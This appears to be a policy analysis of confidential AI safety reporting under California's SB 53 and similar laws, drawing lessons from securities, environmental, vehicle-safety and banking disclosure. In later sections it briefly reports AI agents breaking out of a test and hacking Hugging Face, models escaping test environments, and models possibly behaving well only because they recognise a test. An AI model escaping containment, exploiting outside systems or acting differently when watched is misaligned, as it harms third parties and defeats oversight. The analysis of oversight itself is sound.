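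A company can also avoid disclosure by going private, because rules based on SEC registration don't apply to most privately owned companies. The number of companies filing conflict-minerals reports fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. SEC officials told GAO that mergers, companies going private and changes in what companies made could all have contributed. This doesn't show that any company went private because of the rule, and the cost of a single report would rarely justify doing so.

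Karen Woody, a commentator on securities law, argues in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the mine-safety rule can't fully achieve its purpose of protecting miners because it leaves out those who work for private companies. Woody also thinks the rule stretches the legal idea of materiality, under which companies should disclose what matters to investors.

Buyers of Congolese minerals could also respond by no longer buying from the region. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the law was creating an "Africa-free" market rather than a conflict-free one. Avoiding the region made companies' reports simpler but took work away from honest miners. The damage may be hard to undo. According to *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock* (2025), the minerals trade remained rigid after the United States relaxed its approach, until a surge in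 demand in 2019 forced supply chains to diversify.

**Enforcement was weak.** In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that forcing companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech (DRC is the Democratic Republic of the Congo). SEC staff then said a company would need an independent audit only if it chose to call its products conflict-free. This rewarded vagueness, because a company could avoid the audit by not making that claim.

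In 2017 the staff went further, saying they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out their fuller investigations. The statement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies may have stopped filing because they thought enforcement was unlikely. The law firm Ropes & Gray's guide for companies that file, *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026*, still describes this relief. In June 2026 the House committee's leaders asked President Trump to end the requirement, or at least revise or waive it.

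### Why the mines did better

Hombach and Sellhorn (2019) reviewed research on when reporting rules change the behaviour that companies report. According to Downar and colleagues' summary of that review, a rule needs precise standards and a credible threat of enforcement. It must provide new information or make existing information easier to see, and the information must matter to the company's value. Managers must also have the power and a reason to improve that behaviour.

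The three cases differ most clearly in how much managers can improve what they report. A mine owner can repair a roof, and a steelmaker can replace a furnace. But a phone company has to ask its supplier whether a militia taxed the tin in its circuit boards, and that supplier has to ask another, and so on back to a smelter that may not know either. The threat of tougher penalties would make the phone company ask more often, but wouldn't necessarily get it an answer.

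The mine and carbon figures also measured what the lawmakers wanted to improve. A mining company couldn't lower its true injury figures without making its mines safer. Congress wanted the conflict-minerals reports to help bring peace, but they only described what companies bought. A company could buy all its tin from certified smelters while armed groups made their money from gold instead.

How companies respond to a disclosure rule also depends on how easily they can avoid the problem they have to report. Few mine owners would sell a profitable mine to keep its figures out of their 10-K, so most had to either report the figures as they were or improve them. Buyers of tantalum, however, could often switch to another source.

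The improvements in mines and factories are weak evidence that California's internal-use risk summaries will make AI developers safer. Like mine owners, developers control their own operations, since they run their own models and can restrict how employees use them. But inspectors had been visiting mines for decades, and outside verifiers had been checking British companies' emissions for years, before companies had to put those figures in corporate reports. The new rules made figures that outsiders had already checked more prominent. California's summaries are confidential, and nobody outside the company has checked the information in them.

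## How often should reports be due?

California's default is one summary every three months, the same interval at which American public companies report to investors. Economists have argued for decades about whether that interval is too short. Reporting too often may lead managers to neglect work that takes years to produce results, and the people writing the reports may copy the last one and change the date. But if reports are too far apart, readers learn about a problem after it has done its damage.

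### Do quarterly reports make managers short-sighted?

Suppose a company could build a factory that would lose money for a year and then make a profit for twenty. Investors would see one disappointing result if the company reported annually, but several in a row if it reported quarterly. With quarterly reports, they couldn't easily tell a slow investment from a bad one, so a manager who worries about the share price may decide not to build the factory.

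*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) looked for this effect among American companies between 1950 and 1970. The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had been pressing its listed companies to report quarterly since the 1920s, so each rule made some companies report more often while others carried on as before. The study took 545 cases in which the SEC or an exchange pushed a company to report more often, and matched them with companies of similar size, in the same broad industry, that already reported quarterly.

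The companies that had to report more often cut their yearly investment in buildings and equipment by 1.5 to 1.9 percent of total assets, relative to the others. For a company with $100 million in assets, that is $1.5 million to $1.9 million less each year. The cut lasted at least five years.

Two results suggest that frequent reports led managers to give up worthwhile projects. First, the companies' productivity and sales growth fell. If managers had only stopped wasting money, the companies should have produced as much as before with fewer assets. Second, the cuts came mainly in industries where investments take a long time to pay off, and the companies did not cut short-term assets such as inventories.

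These companies operated in a very different stock market from today's. Kraft and colleagues argue that pressure from share prices has grown since then, so the effect could now be larger. More recent evidence from Britain does not support this. From 2007, British listed companies had to publish two extra statements a year, between their half-yearly and annual reports. In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (2019), Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found virtually no effect on investment, either when the requirement began or after it ended in 2014. By October 2016 only 45 companies, 9 percent of the sample, had stopped issuing the statements. Those that stopped were more likely to lose analyst coverage.

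The two countries may have had different results because American companies had to publish accounts, while British ones only had to describe their general position and any important events. A general description gives investors little to react to.

The British rule also seems to have made some reports less informative. The share of companies that published both sales and earnings figures in their quarterly reports fell from 16 percent in 2005 to 8 percent in 2010. Among companies that had reported quarterly before they had to, it fell from 52 to 19 percent. Nallareddy and colleagues suggest that these companies took the lenient rule as a sign that figures were unnecessary. The financial crisis may also have made companies more reluctant to publish figures, and the study had no comparison group for this result. Still, California's summaries have no required format either, so a developer that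 once volunteered test results could decide that a paragraph of description is enough.

Evidence from Europe and Singapore is mixed. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) cites a European study by Ernstberger and co-authors in which companies that had to start reporting quarterly manipulated their results more, for example by cutting discretionary spending. Nallareddy and colleagues doubt the study's data because its database filled in missing quarters by splitting half-year figures. In Singapore, quarterly reporting lowered the value of smaller companies but did not seem to make managers more short-sighted.

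This concern applies only weakly to California's summaries. Managers become short-sighted when they fear a quick reaction from investors, and investors never see a confidential report. A milder version could occur inside a developer, where a safety team that must show results every quarter might choose tests it can finish in weeks over research that takes two years. Public quarterly scores would strengthen that temptation.

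### The SEC's plan to make quarterly reports optional

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three 10-Qs. According to *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework* (Adams, Lesmes and colleagues, 2026), the new form would ask for the same kinds of information as the 10-Q but cover six months. The SEC's chairman argued in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that rigid rules prevent companies and their investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them.

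The SEC estimates that a company spends about $110,000 on each 10-Q and would save $198,000 a year by switching to semiannual reports. The real saving could be smaller. Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) points out that a company that still announced its earnings every quarter would have to do much of the same work.

By 8 August, 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the SEC's plan, according to a tracker described in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. People who write to a regulator are rarely a representative sample, but *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 62 percent of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers surveyed also opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. Only 32 percent expected companies to keep filing quarterly by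 choice. In Britain about nine in ten companies did, although a short British statement was much cheaper to produce than a 10-Q.

Investors also doubted that the change would make companies think further ahead. In a survey by the CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, 85 percent said that managers' pay and incentives mattered significantly more than a 90-day change in reporting frequency. In late November, when the rule was still a proposal, a group of Wharton School professors including Catherine Schrand and Christina Zhu argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understated its harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

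Even this deregulatory plan would give companies less freedom over timing than SB 53 gives AI developers. A company would have to choose between two intervals near the start of its financial year and could not switch until the next one. SB 53 allows any "reasonable" written schedule and doesn't specify how long the developer must keep to it, so a developer could try to move to a longer interval just before an awkward summary was due. Fixing the schedule for a year at a time would prevent this with almost no extra burden.

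### What repetition does to a report

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, 2017) studied annual reports filed from 1996 to 2013. The reports became longer, more repetitive and harder to read, with more boilerplate and proportionately less hard information. New requirements from the SEC and the accounting standard-setter explained most of the extra length, and nearly all of it came from three topics: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors.

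The risk-factor section of a 10-K is the part most like an AI safety report, since it describes what might go wrong. A company's lawyers have good reason to keep every old warning, because shareholders might sue over an omitted risk, and little reason to delete one that no longer matters. The section therefore tends to grow, and the few risks that worry managers most can be hard to find.

Repetition can also be useful, as Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen showed in *Lazy Prices* (2020). Companies usually write each filing by editing the last one, so a changed passage may contain news. The study used annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014 and scored how closely each one resembled the company's earlier filing. One of its scores is the share of all distinct words in the two filings that appear in both.

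For example, suppose one AI safety summary states "We monitor all internal coding agents" and the next states "We monitor most internal coding agents". The sentences share five words out of seven distinct words, so the similarity score is 5/7, or about 71 percent. A regulator would care a great deal about the change from "all" to "most", but in a 5,000-word report it would barely affect the score. The regulator would therefore need software that marks each edit and a person to read the edits.

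Investors mostly missed the changes in corporate filings. Share prices barely moved when the filings came out, but over the following months companies that had changed their text had lower returns than companies that had not, by as much as 1.88 percentage points a month after adjusting for other factors that affect returns. The changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. A 2025 study by Raluca Chiorean and co-authors, which the SEC cites, similarly found that larger changes to the text of a 10-Q preceded lower returns over the next quarter, and concluded that investors often ignore valuable information in these filings.

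OES could compare California's summaries in the same way, if developers kept the same headings and answered the same questions each time. If a developer rewrote its summary from scratch every quarter, there would be many edits and most would be meaningless. OES should also look for text that should have changed but didn't. If a developer started using a much more capable model but described the same tests and results, it had either not tested the new model or not updated the summary.

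Developers could obscure a change between reports by leaving old sentences alone, or by editing so many that readers miss the important one. Changes are harder to hide in a figure that appears in every report. Investors in chemical companies apparently learned more from a series of pollution figures than from the first year's figure. A regulator could likewise notice if the share of internal AI activity that a developer monitors fell from 98 to 80 percent. A developer could redefine "monitor" to avoid reporting the fall, so it should have to disclose any change in method and recalculate the previous figure using the new one.

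The 10-Q limits repetition by asking only for material changes in risk factors since the annual report. AI laws could likewise require a full report once a year and a short quarterly update that repeats a few key figures and lists what has changed. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News, So Why Keep It* argues that the 10-Q is still useful, even though companies usually announce their earnings before filing it, because it provides a standard record for comparing them. The scholars described in the article favour letting companies choose how often to report, but they also see value in the standard format.

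### Calendar dates or model releases?

Many developers already test a model and write a system card before they release it, so legislators can easily add a reporting duty to that process. But release is a bad time to add work, because the company wants to launch before its rivals and every unfinished task delays the launch. Managers will push safety staff to finish the report quickly, even if that means asking easier questions or cutting short a test that has produced a strange result. The staff may also have to drop more useful safety work to meet the deadline.

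If reports are due only when a model is released, a company also doesn't have to report on models it uses only internally. A model can write code, run experiments or handle sensitive data for months before the public sees it, and thieves could steal its weights during that time. The rule might even encourage developers to keep their best models secret to avoid the paperwork. This incentive is probably weak unless the report could delay or block the release, because selling access to a model would usually be worth far more than a report costs.

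A fixed due date separates the report from the launch. Safety staff know the deadline months ahead, and the company doesn't lose sales while they finish the report. Scheduled reports also cover models that the company never releases. A developer would still feel some pressure if a launch fell in the same week as the deadline, but it could plan around the date.

Release-triggered reports also have advantages. Launching a model exposes millions of new people to it, and some of them will try to misuse it. Customers and outside researchers need information about that model when they start using it, and a quarterly report could arrive two months later. A company that can't release a model without its report also has a strong reason to finish the report. Nothing the company wants depends on a quarterly summary, so managers can give it to a junior employee and ignore it.

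A scheduled report often covers a model only after the company has begun using it. Until the next report arrives, a regulator has to judge the current model's safety from tests of an earlier one. This is reasonable if models improve gradually and the developer's safeguards would also work for a somewhat more capable model, but not if a new model is suddenly much better or has an ability that the old tests didn't cover.

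The two kinds of report therefore suit different risks. A release-triggered report can inform the public about a product, while a scheduled report can inform the regulator about everything the company is running. SB 53 sensibly requires both. To reduce the rush, a law could require only the most urgent safety results at launch and allow another month for the rest.

### Is three months short enough?

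Leading developers now release new models every few months. If a company starts using a new model internally on a random day, the chance that a reporting date falls before the public release is

*t* / *i*,

where *t* is the length of internal use before release and *i* is the interval between reports. If *t* is longer than *i*, a date is certain to fall in that period.

| Internal use before release | Report every 6 months | Report every 3 months | Report every month |
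|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 month | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| 2 months | 33% | 67% | 100% |

If reports are due quarterly and a developer uses a model internally for a month before releasing it, there is only a one-in-three chance that a reporting date falls within that month. The developer could avoid the date entirely by starting internal use the day after a report is due. The next summary could describe the model, but only if it covered the whole period since the last one. A summary of the models in use on the reporting date would miss any that the company had already retired.

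Models may also change a lot within three months. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would grow by about 35 percent between quarterly reports. If it doubled every four months, the increase would be about 68 percent. These are averages, and a single new model can bring several months of progress at once.

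Writing and reading a report adds to the delay. Suppose OES receives each summary a month after the quarter ends. A model that entered use on the first day of the quarter would have been running for four months by then. If task length doubled every four months, the developer could already be using a model that handles tasks twice as long. The summary would be reassuring only if the safeguards had at least that much margin.

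Monthly reports would reduce the delay but require three times as many filings. The main obstacle is the limited time of the people who understand the risks, both at the company and at OES. Money is a smaller obstacle. Even if each summary cost as much as a 10-Q, twelve a year would cost $1.32 million, or about 0.26 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. Monthly reports would also probably contain more boilerplate, since less changes in a month. A quarterly summary is a reasonable compromise if developers must report the most important changes as they happen. If AI systems speed up AI research substantially, reports will need to be more frequent.

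### Reports between the dates

Corporate law has long combined scheduled reports with reports triggered by events. Companies have filed Form 8-K after certain important events since 1936, but the Wheat Report, a 1969 SEC review, concluded that quarterly reports would be more useful to investors than these irregular filings. The SEC introduced the quarterly Form 10-Q the next year and kept the 8-K. It wanted the 10-Q to back up companies' faster announcements with detailed information.

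California's 15-day incident reports can't fully serve the purpose of the 8-K, because most of them are due only after someone has been hurt. A quarterly summary would usually go out of date because of less dramatic changes. A developer might give its engineers a much more capable model, let a model act without human approval, or switch off a monitoring system that produced too many false alarms. None of these is an incident, but each could make last month's risk assessment wrong. The theft of a model's weights should also trigger an immediate report, even if it hasn't led to an injury.

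Legislators would have to define these events carefully, since a developer could argue for weeks about whether a model was "much more capable". Legislators could tie the duty to facts that are harder to dispute, such as the day a model first becomes available to staff outside the team that tests it. The report could be one page long, with the model's name, what it is allowed to do and which safety tests the company has completed. The company would have to say if any tests were unfinished.

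The next quarterly summary could then list every such event since the previous one, or state that there had been none. Without that statement, OES could not tell whether a quarter with no reports had been uneventful or the developer had failed to report something. Proving in court that the statement was false would also be much easier than proving that a paragraph about the company's general approach to safety was misleading.

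## Do government agencies learn from the reports they collect?

An agency learns from reports if they lead it to do something it would not otherwise have done. Its analysts might send questions back to a company, open an investigation or rewrite a rule that turns out to be too weak. American agencies that have collected mandatory reports for decades have differed widely in how much of this they do.

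### Ranking polluters by risk

The toxics inventory counts pounds, not danger, so the EPA built a computer model, called Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators, that turns each plant's reported releases into a score. For air pollution, the model divides the land around a plant into squares about 800 metres wide and estimates how much of the chemical reaches the people in each. The score is

toxicity weight × the sum, over all squares, of (estimated dose × number of people).

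Suppose one plant releases 100,000 pounds of a chemical with a toxicity weight of 10, and another releases 1,000 pounds of a chemical with a weight of 50,000. The first plant releases 100 times as many pounds, but when pounds are multiplied by toxicity weight, the second plant's total is 50 times as high (50 million against 1 million). If ten times as many people live around the first plant, and everything else is equal, the second plant's score is still five times as high.

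EPA staff use the scores to decide which plants, chemicals and places to examine more closely. The scores don't predict how many people will fall ill, and a plant that reports half its true releases gets half its true score. But Bennear's work in Massachusetts suggests the inventory identifies dirty plants more reliably than clean ones, so it suits this kind of screening.

The inventory also helped to change the law. Between 1970 and 1990 the EPA regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants. The first inventory reports showed that factories were releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. The EPA cited that figure when it explained the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which required it to regulate 189 pollutants. Congress might have acted anyway, since the Bhopal disaster had already made toxic air pollution a political issue, but nobody could have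 given it a national total before the inventory. State governments used the figures too, as Bui found with the refineries.

More recently, the EPA used inventory data in its review of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent that it moved to ban in December 2024. Its ability to keep learning this way is now less certain, because in July 2025 it announced that it would close the research office that produced many of the toxicity assessments behind the model's toxicity weights. Plants report pounds of each chemical, and the agency needs such assessments to work out how those amounts affect people.

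### Questions from the SEC

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. SEC staff had not reviewed any annual report Enron filed after 1997. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years.

SEC accountants and lawyers read a company's filings and send a "comment letter" with questions about anything that looks wrong, unclear or incomplete. The company normally has ten business days to reply, and the exchange may take several rounds. The company might satisfy the staff with an explanation, promise to change its next filing or correct the current one. In the mid-2010s the staff reviewed about half of all listed companies each year.

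Rick Johnston and Reining Petacchi found in 2017 that about 17 percent of these exchanges led the company to amend its filing. In 2018 Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Wu Tucker found that after the SEC questioned an industry leader about its risk factors, or a close rival, other companies changed their own risk-factor sections more. More changes don't necessarily mean better disclosure, since a lawyer can respond to a question by just adding more warnings.

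The SEC used to keep the letters confidential unless someone requested them, but in 2004 it decided to publish them once a review ended. Miguel Duro, Jonas Heese and Gaizka Ormazabal compared reviews from before and after the change. Share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings announcements after a review if the letters were public, which suggests that investors found the company's figures more informative. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing its questions with sensitive details removed, even if the safety reports themselves stayed secret.

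This system needs a large staff. By mid-2025 the SEC had about 4,200 employees, down from about 5,000 a year earlier. The three-year rule still requires it to review every company, but it can comply by reviewing them less closely.

### Carmakers' early-warning reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has received quarterly safety reports from carmakers since 2003. Congress ordered them after Firestone tyres came apart on Ford vehicles in crashes that killed more than 200 people. Carmakers must count the death and injury claims, complaints, warranty claims and other signs of trouble for each model, and sort them by the part of the vehicle involved. NHTSA was supposed to use these figures to spot dangerous defects before many people died.

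The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) missed one of the worst car defects. Millions of General Motors cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to airbags that failed to open in a fatal crash. GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report, but the staff overlooked it. GM did not recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

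The Transportation Department's inspector general explained much of this failure in a June 2015 audit. Carmakers had a lot of freedom in how they sorted incidents into 24 broad categories, so one defect could appear under several of them. NHTSA had no process for checking that the reports were complete and accurate. It ran statistical tests on them but had not worked out what results to expect if there were no defect, so its staff could not easily tell signs of a defect from ordinary variation. The staff who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no training in statistics.

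The agency did no better with consumer complaints, another important source of warnings. One employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day, and would have had less than a minute and a half for each even with no other duties.

Honda failed to report about 60 percent of its death and injury claims over eleven years, omitting 1,729 and reporting 1,144. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million, half of it for those omissions, or about $20,000 per missing claim. Honda blamed data-entry mistakes, programming errors and an overly narrow reading of the law. A good analyst might have caught the problem much earlier by comparing Honda's claims per car with those of its rivals.

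NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations and, in December 2015, fined Fiat Chrysler $70 million for similar reporting failures. But in 2023 the inspector general found that the defects office was still missing its own deadlines for completing investigations. NHTSA now also collects crash reports on driverless cars.

### Too many reports from banks

American banks must report transactions that may involve crime to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Specific events trigger these suspicious-activity reports, not a schedule, but they are an example of an agency receiving far more reports than it can read. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year, when it had roughly 300 employees, which is more than 15,000 reports per employee.

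Banks have good reason to report too much. Suppose a report costs a bank $500 to prepare, and the fine for failing to report a crime is $1 million. The bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to that fine (500 / 1,000,000). If the government raises the fine to $10 million to make banks more careful, that threshold falls to 1 in 20,000, and most of the extra reports are about innocent customers.

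The economist Előd Takáts modeled this problem in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". If a bank reports everything, the government can't tell which transactions the bank really suspects. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would not file the weakest ones.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them about their reports from 2017. At the median bank, police and other investigators followed up on about 4 percent. The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure understates the reports' value because investigators can search the database years later without contacting the bank. FinCEN linked banks' reports to about one in six active FBI investigations in the 2023 financial year. The database therefore works reasonably well as an archive for someone who already has a suspect, but less well as a warning system. In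 October 2025, FinCEN tried to reduce defensive paperwork by telling banks they don't have to document every decision not to file.

Scheduled reports are unlikely to overwhelm AI offices. If ten companies counted as large frontier developers, California would receive about 40 internal-use risk summaries a year. California also defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that developers are more likely to report too few than too many.

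### Why some agencies learned more

NHTSA's failure is the most worrying precedent for AI, because its reports had several features that California's lack. Carmakers filed them every quarter, in a standard format, with an agency that could fine them and order recalls. These features didn't help much because the agency didn't verify the figures and its staff couldn't interpret them.

The EPA didn't verify its figures well either, but it had scientists who could estimate the danger from pounds of a chemical, and its screening could tolerate a fair amount of error. SEC staff are legally required to review every company. They know accounting, and they routinely ask questions that companies expect to answer. Outside auditors also check the annual accounts before the SEC sees them.

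The four agencies have very different jobs, so comparing them can't prove which condition matters most. Expertise seems hardest to do without, since an agency that can't understand a report can't ask good questions about it or notice an implausible figure. A duty to read the reports seems nearly as important. Before 2002 the SEC had plenty of experts, but none of them was looking at Enron's latest annual reports.

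### Who receives the AI reports?

The American offices are only starting, while the European AI Office has been building up since 2024.

| | California: OES | New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two positions proposed for SB 53 | First full-time hire announced in September 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, covering all its work |
| Money | $618,000 a year proposed | Large developers share the running costs | EU budget |
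| Who may see the confidential reports | Staff with a specific need to know | The office, and other government bodies it chooses | Officials and experts bound by confidentiality |
| Power to make reporting rules | Only to accept equivalent federal incident rules | Broad | Can demand documents and test models itself |
| What it must publish | Anonymised incident data each year from January 2027 | A broader yearly report from January 2028 | A list of models with systemic risk |

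### California's two positions

The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gave OES, which receives the reports, two positions and $618,000 a year to implement SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). About one in a thousand of OES's 1,914 positions in that budget would therefore work on frontier AI. The state's Department of Justice, which would bring any lawsuit, would get eight positions and $2.2 million, over three times as much money.

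Two people could carefully read 40 summaries a year, at 20 each. But the budget proposal describes their job as setting up channels for incident reports and internal-use risk summaries, and doesn't mention analysing them. The legislature's earlier cost estimates left out OES because late amendments had changed the bill.

Cal OES added the filings to its existing cybersecurity operation, and developers submit them through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The centre's analysts can probably judge whether a model could help hackers. They are less likely to know whether a test for biological-weapons knowledge was too easy, or whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

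OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who previously worked at Oxford on a major report about implementing SB 53. Two other contributors to that report have moved to AI companies, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. States have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies they oversee, and usually offer much lower pay.

OES can't easily make up for a small staff by drawing on outside expertise or improving the reports. The need-to-know rule limits whom it can consult. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law gives OES no general power to make rules. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, OES can make rules accepting a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. It could also publish a voluntary template. A developer could refuse to use it, but might prefer a clear form to guessing what the state wants.

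California's OES has been slow to finish its own reports on disasters. After a declared emergency, it has to write an "after-action" report on what went well and badly. According to a California Legislature analysis of a bill to speed up these reports, 23 were still in progress, some dating back to 2017. OES interprets the law as giving it 180 days from the end of the emergency declaration, which may come years after the disaster. It told LAist that timelines vary because of the scale, complexity and number of the reviews. Reading reports on AI models is a different job from writing reports on wildfires, but both require OES to find time for analysis while it deals with the next emergency.

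OES's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, could contain very little. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), so the report may leave out the best-known AI incident of the year. Because the report covers only incidents, the public will also have no way to tell whether OES learned anything from the internal-use risk summaries.

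### New York's head start on powers

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has stronger powers but began hiring late. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office has since opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) says the unit is meant to protect residents' safety and privacy from AI.

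Charging developers for the office's running costs should make it easier to pay for technical staff, because their salaries won't compete directly with schools and hospitals in the state budget. The Department of Financial Services has also regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade, so it has experience overseeing companies that know more about their systems than it does.

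An early test will be how the office handles requests to report less often. Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider whether to seek an agreement to file internal-use risk summaries less often than every three months. The office could ask for something in return, such as a standard set of figures in every report.

Sharing reports between states would let several small offices pool their expertise. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. California and Illinois will receive summaries under provisions with almost the same wording, so three offices may soon be reading similar documents about the same models. An office that noticed a developer had told another state something different would have good reason to question the developer. But California's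 law doesn't clearly allow OES to share its copies, so New York might have to do most of the sharing at first.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many worked on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. That year it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety, including tests for weapons-related knowledge and loss of control. The contracts alone were worth more than ten times OES's proposed yearly budget for SB 53.

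The office can check a developer's report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand further documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. If a report said a model refused to help with cyberattacks, the office could try to get the model to help with one. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk. NHTSA had no comparable routine for checking carmakers' early-warning figures, and SB 53 gives OES no express power to test a model.

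### Turning filings into evidence

SB 53 was partly meant to help the state learn how to regulate AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind the law, called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which Chen helped write, explains how this should work. Governments may adopt bad rules if they act before they understand a fast-changing technology, but people may get hurt if governments wait. The law tries to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and the government checks what they say.

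Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think early implementation decisions will matter for years, including how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials prioritize incidents. They also say California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. So far, the state has to take the internal-use risk summaries largely on trust, because it has no audit, no right to inspect and no second set of measurements.

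*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation that broadly supports SB 53, warned that the quarterly summaries could become a formality that companies file even when nothing has changed. It said this could obscure the real risks unless OES analysed the information and shared it in ways that improved regulators' understanding. Even a statement that nothing has changed has some value, but the objection about analysis is strong, because the law lets OES decide whether to analyse the summaries at all.

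The commentary also predicted that empty reports might push legislators towards heavier regulation. California is already considering it, but in response to safety incidents rather than empty reports. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

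The state's Government Operations Agency consulted OES on the recommendations, so the confidential filings may have influenced them. But the announcement doesn't mention the filings, and anyone who followed the news could have learned about the Hugging Face break-in. California rewrote its plans within a year of the law taking effect, which is quick for a government, though it may have learned more from publicized incidents than from the reports it required.

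## What happened when makers of driverless cars and hiring software had to report?

Companies that test driverless cars in California have had to report on them every year since 2014, and New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023. Both rules are older than the laws on frontier models, so researchers have had time to study what companies filed.

### What counts as a disengagement?

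When a company tests a self-driving car, a human usually sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. California defined a "disengagement" as any time the automated driving stopped because the technology failed or because safety required the human to take control at once. For each one, the California Code of Regulations' *Section 227.50* required the company to report the type of road, the cause, and whether the human or the car ended the automated driving. The company also had to report the miles each car drove itself each month.

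People can disagree about whether a takeover was necessary for safety. Suppose a cyclist swerves and the test driver grabs the wheel. One company might report a disengagement, while another might replay the moment in a simulator, decide the car would have braked in time, and report nothing. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will also report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even though its tests are probably safer.

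Apple's figures show how much the definition of a disengagement mattered. For all of 2018, Apple reported almost one disengagement per mile. Partway through that year it began counting only "important" disengagements, and by that count its cars drove about 2,000 miles per disengagement.

Even the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has described the old rule much more broadly than the regulation defines it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new regulations describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones.

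### A misleading ranking

Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu came first, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement, up from about 200 the year before. Waymo, Google's sister company, had about 13,000. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles that year, compared with Waymo's 1.45 million, and had reported six disengagements, so three more would have put it behind Waymo.

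A company could also improve its ranking by testing on easier roads. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an analysis of early reports, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog noted that the car-parts maker Delphi had 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles. The causes included construction zones, pedestrians and lane changes in heavy traffic, which are all more common in some places than others.

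Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 500 miles on city streets. If the company splits 100,000 miles evenly between them, the car disengages 5 times on freeways and 100 times on streets, or once every 952 miles overall. If the company drives 90 percent of the miles on freeways, the car disengages 9 times on freeways and 20 times on streets, or once every 3,448 miles. The company's score is 3.6 times better without any change to the car, and the company has learned less about the streets, where the car disengages most often.

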